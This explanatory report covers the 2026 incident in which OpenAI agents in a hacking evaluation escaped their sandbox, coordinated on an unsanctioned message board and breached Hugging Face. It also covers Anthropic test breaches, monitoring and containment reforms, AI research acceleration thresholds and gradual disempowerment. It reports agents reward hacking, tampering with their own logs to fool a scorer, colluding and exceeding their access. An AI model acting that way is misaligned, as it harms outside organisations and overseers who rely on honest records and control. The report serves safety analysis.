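OpenAI (2026) said in its first public account, on 21 July, that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR's later investigation found that they did so mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes for any task.

The agents had read the published paper about ExploitGym, which describes a check on whether an agent used the specified flaw. They assumed the scorer would reject codes obtained any other way, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have submitted their codes and received full marks, and the attack did not improve their scores.

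Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The problem is old and usually minor. Here the agents were still only trying to pass a test, but they did things that would be serious crimes if people did them. A threat model that starts with a malicious user or a power-seeking model would not cover this route to harm.

The figures for agents and messages are more certain than the account of the agents' motives. METR and its partner Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them. METR says it cannot rule out that Sol misled it, and found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.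 The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training.

### Two months of warning signs

The agents had begun communicating well before July. OpenAI's technical report traces the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on the shared server asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and getting internet access it should not have had.

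On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the board. The on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed the server, and staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the server, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents had a new board running the next day.

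OpenAI says that the leaders handling the crash did not know about the board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had breached its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They covered many training runs and most of the staff's use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the attack took place. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

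OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This suggests that monitoring could have prevented the breach if someone had acted on the alert. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so the replay was an easier test than an unfamiliar incident would be.

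### Had the frameworks named the risk?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had named parts of this risk. Cybersecurity was a Tracked Category, and long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards were Research Categories. None of these categories describes agents that recruit one another, but that gap was not the main problem, because OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure a danger the framework already listed.

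The process failed when OpenAI had to decide which safeguards the test itself needed. Its framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not yet classified any model at that level. The process failed again when staff saw the warning signs and let the tests continue.

OpenAI had also named loss of control in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published less than two months before the attack. The framework describes three tiers of ability, which are exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement.

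| Tier | Ability to work independently | Ability to deceive and avoid detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but below expert level | Shows basic awareness of its situation when testers draw it out, and deceives in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably avoids detection by various tests, including monitoring of its chain of thought |
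| 3 | Surpasses the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect that it is evading human control, or rule this out |

The July agents don't fit neatly into any tier. They tried to deceive the scorer without being prompted to, which goes beyond Tier 1. But they didn't show the evasion described in Tier 2, because they wrote their plans openly in their chains of thought, where OpenAI's monitors later found them easily. OpenAI lost control of the agents for days because no monitor was checking what they wrote. All three tiers describe a single model and rate its ability to evade monitoring, so they cannot show whether the monitoring is switched on.

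Anthropic disclosed in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to The Next Web. Anadolu Agency added that the incidents dated back to April and that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and its threshold for misaligned AI depends on wide access to sensitive assets, which a model under test should not have. But Anthropic set up its tests incorrectly and gave models a route to real targets. The policy covered the danger of a misaligned model, but not during testing, where the problem occurred.

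METR notes that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised unsanctioned message boards, and it cites an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber tests.

### Were these ordinary security failures?

Much of what went wrong at OpenAI would be familiar to any security team. Thousands of agents shared a flawed server and its login details, nobody monitored the tests closely enough, and staff restarted the tests before they understood the previous breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. The title of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) shows how some security specialists read the evidence. Anthropic's incidents began with configuration errors.

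On this view, developers need better security, not a new category of risk. OpenAI's own technical report partly supports this. It calls the incident "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" and says that basic protections such as isolation and strict limits on access remain vital. If the shared server had been secure, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face through it.

But the agents behaved differently even though the flaws in the server were the same for all of them. OpenAI found that agents with more computing time for reasoning were more likely to join the message board. Agents with impossible tasks dominated the discussions, and some agents read about the attack and declined to join it. The flaws explain how agents could get out, but not why so many kept looking for a way out or why most of those on the board then attacked another company.

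Training seems to have contributed. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had helped produce the research model and found that the model increasingly probed systems outside its task during the run. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. The rate of serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose. OpenAI thinks this developed from legitimate training in which agents learned to work together.

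This evidence comes from OpenAI alone, but the company had little to gain by exaggerating the fault in its training, since blaming a faulty server would have been less embarrassing. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to check whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether a developer's remedies would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

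The security explanation therefore shows how to stop a repeat of the July attack, but it is an incomplete guide to the next incident. An ordinary configuration error, which does little harm if the software never looks for errors to exploit, is much more dangerous when thousands of persistent agents are searching for a way around an obstacle. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack "a major warning shot".

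### When a model recognises a test

When a model recognises a test, the result shows only how it behaves in tests. Suppose a model breaks a rule once in every 1,000 ordinary tasks but only once in 100,000 when it recognises a test. Testers who ran it 10,000 times would probably see no violations, although the same number of ordinary tasks would produce about ten. The model may have learned different habits for tasks that look like tests, without deliberately hiding anything.

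In July, the agents seem to have behaved worse because they recognised the test. OpenAI calls what they did metagaming, which means reasoning about how a test or training task works in order to score higher. Metagaming can also make the score misleading. An agent that submitted a code it had worked out by cheating would have got credit for a skill it had not shown. The agents' ExploitGym scores would also not have included their success in breaking into Hugging Face.

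Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found that at least 20 per cent of the agents it studied expressed an interest in doing this, and that about 7 per cent altered parts of them, always in small trials. The agents that gave a reason said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. METR found the altered entries in transcripts that OpenAI gave it, but OpenAI says that no attempt it observed changed the logs that its scorers and monitors use. These accounts are hard to reconcile, which matters because investigators depend on such records.

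The agents made no similar attempt to alter their chains of thought, which is why those records were so useful afterwards. That could change if developers penalise a model for writing down a plan to cheat, because it may learn to leave the plan out and cheat anyway. For this reason, OpenAI recommended in September that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning during training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also suggested that developers track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which this would block further progress. Such a limit would show when a developer could no longer trust its own tests, which an ordinary capability threshold does not do.

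### Risks that belong to groups of agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals work against each other. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to stay independent.

All of these occurred in the attack on Hugging Face, more than a year after the paper appeared. One agent kept sending updates that blocked other agents' work, and it ignored their requests to pause. Some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Using the message board was a form of collusion, because OpenAI's test relied on each agent working alone. The conflict may have limited the harm to Hugging Face, so disagreement among agents is not always bad for others.

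Collusion can be hard to find by examining agents one at a time. If several rival shops let AI agents set their prices, each agent could learn that the others match its price cuts and stop cutting, so customers would pay more. No agent would have broken a rule or shown an unusual ability, and each would pass if tested alone.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, might first arise from many narrower agents combining their skills rather than from one very capable model. If so, a group of agents could have a dangerous ability even though every model in it remained below its developer's thresholds. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deal with each other inside controlled virtual economies, with rules for transactions, records that auditors can check, and ways to track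 each agent's reputation.

The July attack gives this idea only limited support. The agents divided up the work and together achieved more than one agent probably could have. But nearly all were copies of the same highly capable model. They combined information and computing time rather than the different skills of narrower systems, and the result was far from general intelligence.

The attack does show that a group of agents can leave resources for agents that arrive later. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's server and used it to regain administrator control. A test that started each agent in a clean environment would have underestimated what the new model could do with earlier agents' help.

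A developer could study these effects by running many copies of a model together and comparing them with copies working alone. It could also plant messages from other agents and measure how often the model followed them. Such tests would be expensive to run and difficult to interpret. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits just to analyse the July records. A developer would also find it hard to test its agents with competitors' agents, even though the two may interact once customers start using them.

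### What OpenAI changed by November

As a first response, OpenAI had shut down the research model and restricted access to its weights by late July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused other research that let models run code or use tools that could reach the internet.

OpenAI then rebuilt its containment so that one failure should not be enough for an agent to escape. Untrusted code now has to run inside a virtual machine, with separate network controls around the sandbox and around the whole cluster. By November, the company had concluded that it should train frontier models without any live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes or contact agents they should be isolated from. This tests what models can do as a group,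 which OpenAI's earlier testing seems not to have covered.

The expanded monitoring starts with automated probes that look for suspicious patterns inside the model. Other models then review its reasoning and use of tools. If the concern remains, more AI agents examine the full transcript and decide whether to alert a person. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI has also built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*).

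OpenAI is also changing how it trains models. It is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognising an impossible task and stopping safely or asking for clarification. Other training teaches agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, including other agents. OpenAI plans to set levels of misbehaviour at which staff must intervene during a training run.

With these measures in place, a model in training exploited a configuration error on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. Business Today reports that monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, the alert that exposed the agents came 11 days after they first gained internet access. The September incident is better evidence than the replay that the monitoring works, because nobody had tuned the system to it. But containment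 had failed again, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI now requires safety reviews before internal use and before release, because the safeguards it relies on change at each stage. During training, it relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because it is less certain how the model will behave. Once employees use a model, it may have access to the internet, company messages and internal code, so a sandbox offers less protection. OpenAI then relies more on the model behaving well, along with monitoring and limits built into the surrounding software. Misjudging the model's tendencies therefore becomes more harmful as the model moves towards release.

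Monitoring may also work less well on groups of agents. The first message in May was only a request for a missing file, and a reviewer who saw only that transcript might reasonably have ignored it. The danger became clear from the pattern across many agents. OpenAI's monitors now look for unauthorised communication, but reviewing each transcript separately could still miss a plan whose parts all seem harmless.

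On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. The July agents mostly wrote down what they were doing, so an assessment of covert behaviour would address only part of the danger they revealed.

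## Can risk management keep up if AI speeds up AI research?

Current risk management could not keep up with AI research at five times its 2024 pace, which OpenAI defines as critical, unless a company stopped development to catch up. There is no public evidence that any company has reached that speed. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. At that pace, some safety reviews already come out after the company has trained newer models.

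OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all list AI speeding up AI research as a risk in their frameworks. Unlike the other risks they list, it affects how well a company can deal with all of them. A model that speeds up research leaves a company less time to find out what the next model can do, work out how that could cause harm, write a test and build safeguards. OpenAI fears that new capabilities and dangers could emerge so fast that its oversight would be "insufficient to identify and mitigate new risks", including risks to human control of the AI itself.

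A new danger could then do harm before it was included in any framework. This concern extends beyond the companies' critics. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, wrote a paper on the subject in September 2026 with OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others.

### How the three companies measure acceleration

A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold, High, when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024.

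OpenAI defines Critical as fully automated AI research and gives two signs of it, either of which is enough. One is an AI agent that works as a superhuman research scientist. The other is a model that brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one-fifth the time equivalent progress took in 2024. The company would have to be able to sustain that pace for several months.

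Anthropic measures the pace of progress. In February 2026 it set its threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noted that this could mean either that models improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant models improving twice as fast.

Google has two thresholds for AI's effect on AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level when Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

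| Threshold | What it measures | Compared with | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help for each researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | One skilled assistant each |
| OpenAI, Critical | Skill of an AI scientist, or time per model generation | Human scientists, or the pace of 2024 | Superhuman, or five times as fast |
| Anthropic | Pace of progress in capabilities | The pace of 2018 to 2024 | Twice as fast |
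| Google, acceleration | Pace of progress | "Historical rates" | "Substantially" faster |
| Google, automation | Work that AI can take over | Google's research teams | All the work of any team |

These measures can give very different results for the same company. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Staff using its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. But METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's pace of progress had increased by a factor of 1.9. Researchers who code faster still have to wait for training runs to finish and decide which ideas to try.

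METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) used the figure for code to estimate research output. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Under that assumption, every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, a doubling of output would not settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because the threshold depends on how fast models improve.

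Under Anthropic's previous policy, from March 2025, the lower of two thresholds for AI research was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it published the rewritten policy with the twofold measure. Measuring the pace of progress avoids the need to define entry-level work, but the clearest evidence comes only after progress has sped up.

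Google also plans to use its own rate of progress as evidence of whether AI is speeding up AI research. For most dangers, it tests cautiously because attackers may work harder than Google to draw out a model's abilities. But it does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does. It also expects acceleration to come from models combined with research workflows, so a test of one model on its own could miss it.

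### How many generations fit between two reviews

If AI research speeds up, more model generations could appear between a company's risk reports. In OpenAI's example of a fivefold speed-up, a generation takes four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If a company published risk reports 26 weeks apart, roughly the longest interval Anthropic allows, 26 ÷ 20 = 1.3 generations would appear between reports at the 2024 pace. At OpenAI's Critical pace of four weeks per generation, 26 ÷ 4 = 6.5 would appear.

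This calculation assumes that every generation is an equally large step and that the pace stays constant. It also combines OpenAI's threshold with Anthropic's reporting interval, so it is not a forecast for either company. The table repeats the calculation for an eleven-week outside investigation, the length of METR's at Anthropic, and for the yearly review that Google sets as a minimum for its framework.

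| Activity | Generations at the 2024 pace (20 weeks each) | At twice the pace (10 weeks each) | At five times the pace (4 weeks each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside investigation, 11 weeks | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Interval between risk reports, 26 weeks | 1.3 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| Yearly framework review, 52 weeks | 2.6 | 5.2 | 13 |

Companies can reassess risks ahead of schedule. Google says it may run its tests more often if progress reduces its safety margin, and Anthropic can update its assessment of an individual model between reports. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks quickly, as Anthropic did when it published four versions of its policy between late February and late May 2026. AI can speed up safety work too, as when METR used a model to read transcripts of the July attack on Hugging Face.

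Other work is harder to speed up. A study of whether people come to depend on a chatbot takes months, however fast a computer analyses the results. Rewriting a safety framework can also take longer than building a model. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework in August, then released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, apparently before the new framework was ready.

### What METR found at Anthropic

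Anthropic has had trouble establishing how much AI speeds up its own research. Its February 2026 Risk Report relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and that the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and lack of detail.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double, but that a private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

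METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By the time the review came out on 5 November, Anthropic had finished training two newer models, one in August or September and the other in September or October, according to The Indian Express.

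METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, was broader and covered the newer models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, conducting about 15 interviews and examining internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

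METR's main evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Progress on tasks with vague goals could be slower.

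The figure depends heavily on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that reasonable alternatives gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. One explanation for the lower all-developer figure is that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores showed, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

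METR also had to estimate how much of the speed-up came from AI, and roughly guessed 80 per cent. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. This simple calculation assumes the causes are independent, but it shows how Anthropic could measure nearly double the progress and still argue that AI had not doubled it.

The choice of baseline could push the result the other way. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's threshold refers to 2018 to 2024. If progress was already faster than usual during METR's baseline period, the speed-up measured against Anthropic's baseline would be larger. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have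 been crossed, though she was not describing METR's official finding.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up too. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its own policy.

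McCandlish's second reason is serious because publishing the best evidence of acceleration could cause more of it. Full public disclosure may therefore be the wrong remedy. Independent reviewers with access to the private data can check a company's conclusions without giving its methods to competitors. The public must then trust the reviewers, but that is better than relying on the company alone.

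### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share, as rated by Anthropic's own models, rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. In September, the company still reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude could be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and close to fully automating it by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining work will be about as easy to automate as the work Claude already leads. OpenAI's figures give some reason to doubt that.

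In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. But OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Giving agents more suitable work could raise the success rate even if the agents were no better.

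Success also varies greatly with the task. Without help, the agents completed 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35 per cent of those to launch a run and 25 per cent of those to write code for running finished models. Researchers complained that agents lacked "research taste", the judgement needed to choose promising ideas, and produced poor work that people had to review closely.

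People still supplied most of the important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers responsible for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea they identified. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

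OpenAI also asked 28 researchers whether they would prefer to work with its latest internal model or with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. All but one chose the latest model. The question closely resembles OpenAI's High threshold. *2027*, a personal blog by therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement. That rating would fit the survey result, although preferring a model is weaker evidence than producing more with it.

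All these figures come from OpenAI, with no outside check comparable to METR's work at Anthropic. A High rating would also do little to slow research, because the only safeguard OpenAI lists specifically for self-improvement at that level is stronger security. It is meant to give the company time to prepare for Critical, so its value depends on how much time passes between the two levels.

### Faster research without an intelligence explosion

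The idea of an "intelligence explosion" dates from 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines. Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for AI that builds more capable successors, which then do the same. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) calls this idea speculative. Salvaggio notes that METR's best evidence is hidden from the public and that Anthropic was about to sell shares, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

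A company preparing to sell shares may benefit from appearing to improve very quickly. But Anthropic also had a reason to understate its pace, because crossing its own threshold could bring more scrutiny. In August, its public estimate sounded lower than its private one. Outside access to the data matters because we can't tell from these incentives which estimate is right.

Research so far also offers little support for a runaway process. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) surveyed ways AI systems improve themselves and found no established case of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Existing studies do show that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. Progress may depend on good feedback and independent checks, and changes that help separately may interfere with each other.

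METR did not find fully automated research at Anthropic either. Employees described AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It also found no significant bottleneck in ideas, data or computing that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR is not confident in this last finding, because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

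Safety frameworks could fall behind even if sceptics are right that runaway self-improvement won't happen. If AI research doubled in speed once and then stopped accelerating, there would still be only half as much time to study each generation of models. The Business Standard reported in November that nobody had achieved fully autonomous self-improvement, but it described the same concern that successor models would arrive with less time to evaluate them.

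Forecasts have given companies little warning so far. According to Mowshowitz, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If METR's new estimate is correct, a safety plan based on those forecasts would have assumed more time than companies had.

### Would OpenAI's Critical threshold work in time?

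At Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This would let safety staff catch up before new generations arrived. But a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the halt would come too late. If OpenAI waited for several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, about three years' worth could accumulate before the halt. The exact amount depends on the length of the wait, since three months would contain 15 months' worth and six months would contain 30.

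This criticism applies to only one of the two signs of Critical, the pace of progress. The other sign, a superhuman research agent, would also trigger the halt, perhaps before the pace reached five times that of 2024. But OpenAI has not published a test for whether an agent has reached that level. The post makes a similar complaint about the first sign, saying that OpenAI does not define a "generational improvement" precisely enough to compare one release with another. It adds that self-improvement was the only Tracked Category for which the GPT-5.5 system card listed no outside evaluators.

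The post instead proposes halting development when an independent body finds that a model can succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. This limit would give companies a definite number and take the decision away from them. But testers would need a large set of two-month tasks and would have to know how long people take to do them. Building such a test could take longer than training a new model.

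A halt may also be short, because OpenAI can resume as soon as it decides that it has specified suitable protections. OpenAI makes the same promise for models that reach Critical in cybersecurity, yet it released Astra, with added safeguards, in the same month that it confirmed the model had reached that level. That may have been reasonable, but it shows that crossing the threshold does not guarantee a long period for research.

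OpenAI says its new safety cases and stricter evidence requirements already slow the release of models, and that it has paused training or held models back when it needed more time. If safety work can delay the next step, frameworks have a better chance of keeping up. But delaying a release does not necessarily slow research. The acceleration at Anthropic came from unreleased models that its own staff were using. Google requires safeguards for high-risk internal use at its AI research thresholds, but does not make those safeguards a condition of further development.

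## Which harms could build up slowly, without a single disaster?

People could gradually lose influence over their economies, cultures and governments as AI takes over work that these institutions now need people to do. A small group could also spend years gathering the means to take power, even if the final seizure took only days. The frameworks that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote for themselves have no separate domain for either of these dangers, for the loss of paid work, or for damage to what people know.

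### Why Google DeepMind set structural risk aside

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts the ways AI could severely harm humanity into four groups, to keep risks with similar remedies together.

Misuse happens when a user tells a system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker uses it to attack a power station. Misalignment happens when the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, for example by giving a wrong answer that it knows will pass checks. A mistake happens when the system causes harm without knowing it. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line that it doesn't know needs maintenance. A harm is a structural risk if changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

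The definition of structural risk can be used to test whether a harm is structural. Suppose every large accountancy firm in a country stops hiring trainees because AI can do their work, and fifteen years later hardly anyone has enough experience to check the AI's accounts. The result would have been much the same if one firm had kept its trainees or one developer had made its model more reliable, so this harm would count as structural.

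Shah and colleagues focus on misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary engineering practices, such as testing, to work about as well on AI's errors as on people's. Severe harm from human error is already extremely unlikely, though they admit this is partly because they set a high threshold for "severe".

They leave out structural risks for a different reason. Each one may need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that a developer would struggle to create. That difficulty is no reason to think structural risks are smaller or less likely than the others.

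The paper covers only severe harm, partly because nobody can wait to see such harm happen before deciding how to prevent it. A harm that builds up over decades seems to leave more time, but some researchers expect this kind of harm to weaken people's ability to respond, which would make the extra time less useful.

### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could permanently disempower humanity without rebelling or making any sudden leap in ability.

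The argument starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, if imperfectly. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A coffee shop needs farmers, drivers, baristas and customers with wages to spend. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even a dictator who ruins the country's workforce ends up with less money and a weaker army.

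AI could remove the need for people in work and decision-making. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would be slower than competitors that did not, and might go out of business. Governments would face similar pressure from rival states. Students might stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, and employers might stop paying for training, which would make AI even more attractive. This could happen even if everyone acted sensibly and nobody wanted the overall result.

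If AI did most of the work, people would have less power to put pressure on companies. Strikes would do little to a company that relied mostly on AI, and people with no money to spend couldn't hurt it much by boycotting it. Companies that had gained from automation could spend their profits on lobbying for more of it. Eventually people would be unable to command resources or affect important decisions.

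Gradual disempowerment could end in two ways. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, but most economic activity serves AI systems and people cannot redirect it. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

### How well do the steps hold up?

The claim that economies depend on people is the easiest to check. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and Kulveit and colleagues report that workers have received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century.

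Workers' share of income stayed stable through that century despite electrification, factory automation and computers, which also counts against the argument. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people could move to more complex ones, whereas AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work. That is a forecast, and OpenAI's agents still fail at many research tasks that would take a person a few hours.

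The best evidence of how governments behave when they need their citizens less comes from states that live on oil revenue. They need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions may survive if people build them before the government stops needing its citizens. But Norway still relies on its citizens to do most of its work and to pay taxes, so AI could be a much harder test of such institutions.

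Culture is harder to assess. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers would usually die with them. AI systems that create and pass on ideas could remove this limit. Their example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

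Sydney shows that a pattern can pass between models through published text. But people spread it because they found it funny or alarming, and developers now usually adjust their models to suppress it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and treats culture as where disempowerment begins, because people form the values they use to govern everything else there. It claims that social media algorithms have already shifted election results, but the source it cites is from 2014, which is too early to settle the matter.

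The final step, from dependence to permanent loss of influence, needs the most support. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence alone does not establish either condition. For example, a city depends completely on its water company, but the city council can still fine or replace it.

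### Would people let it happen?

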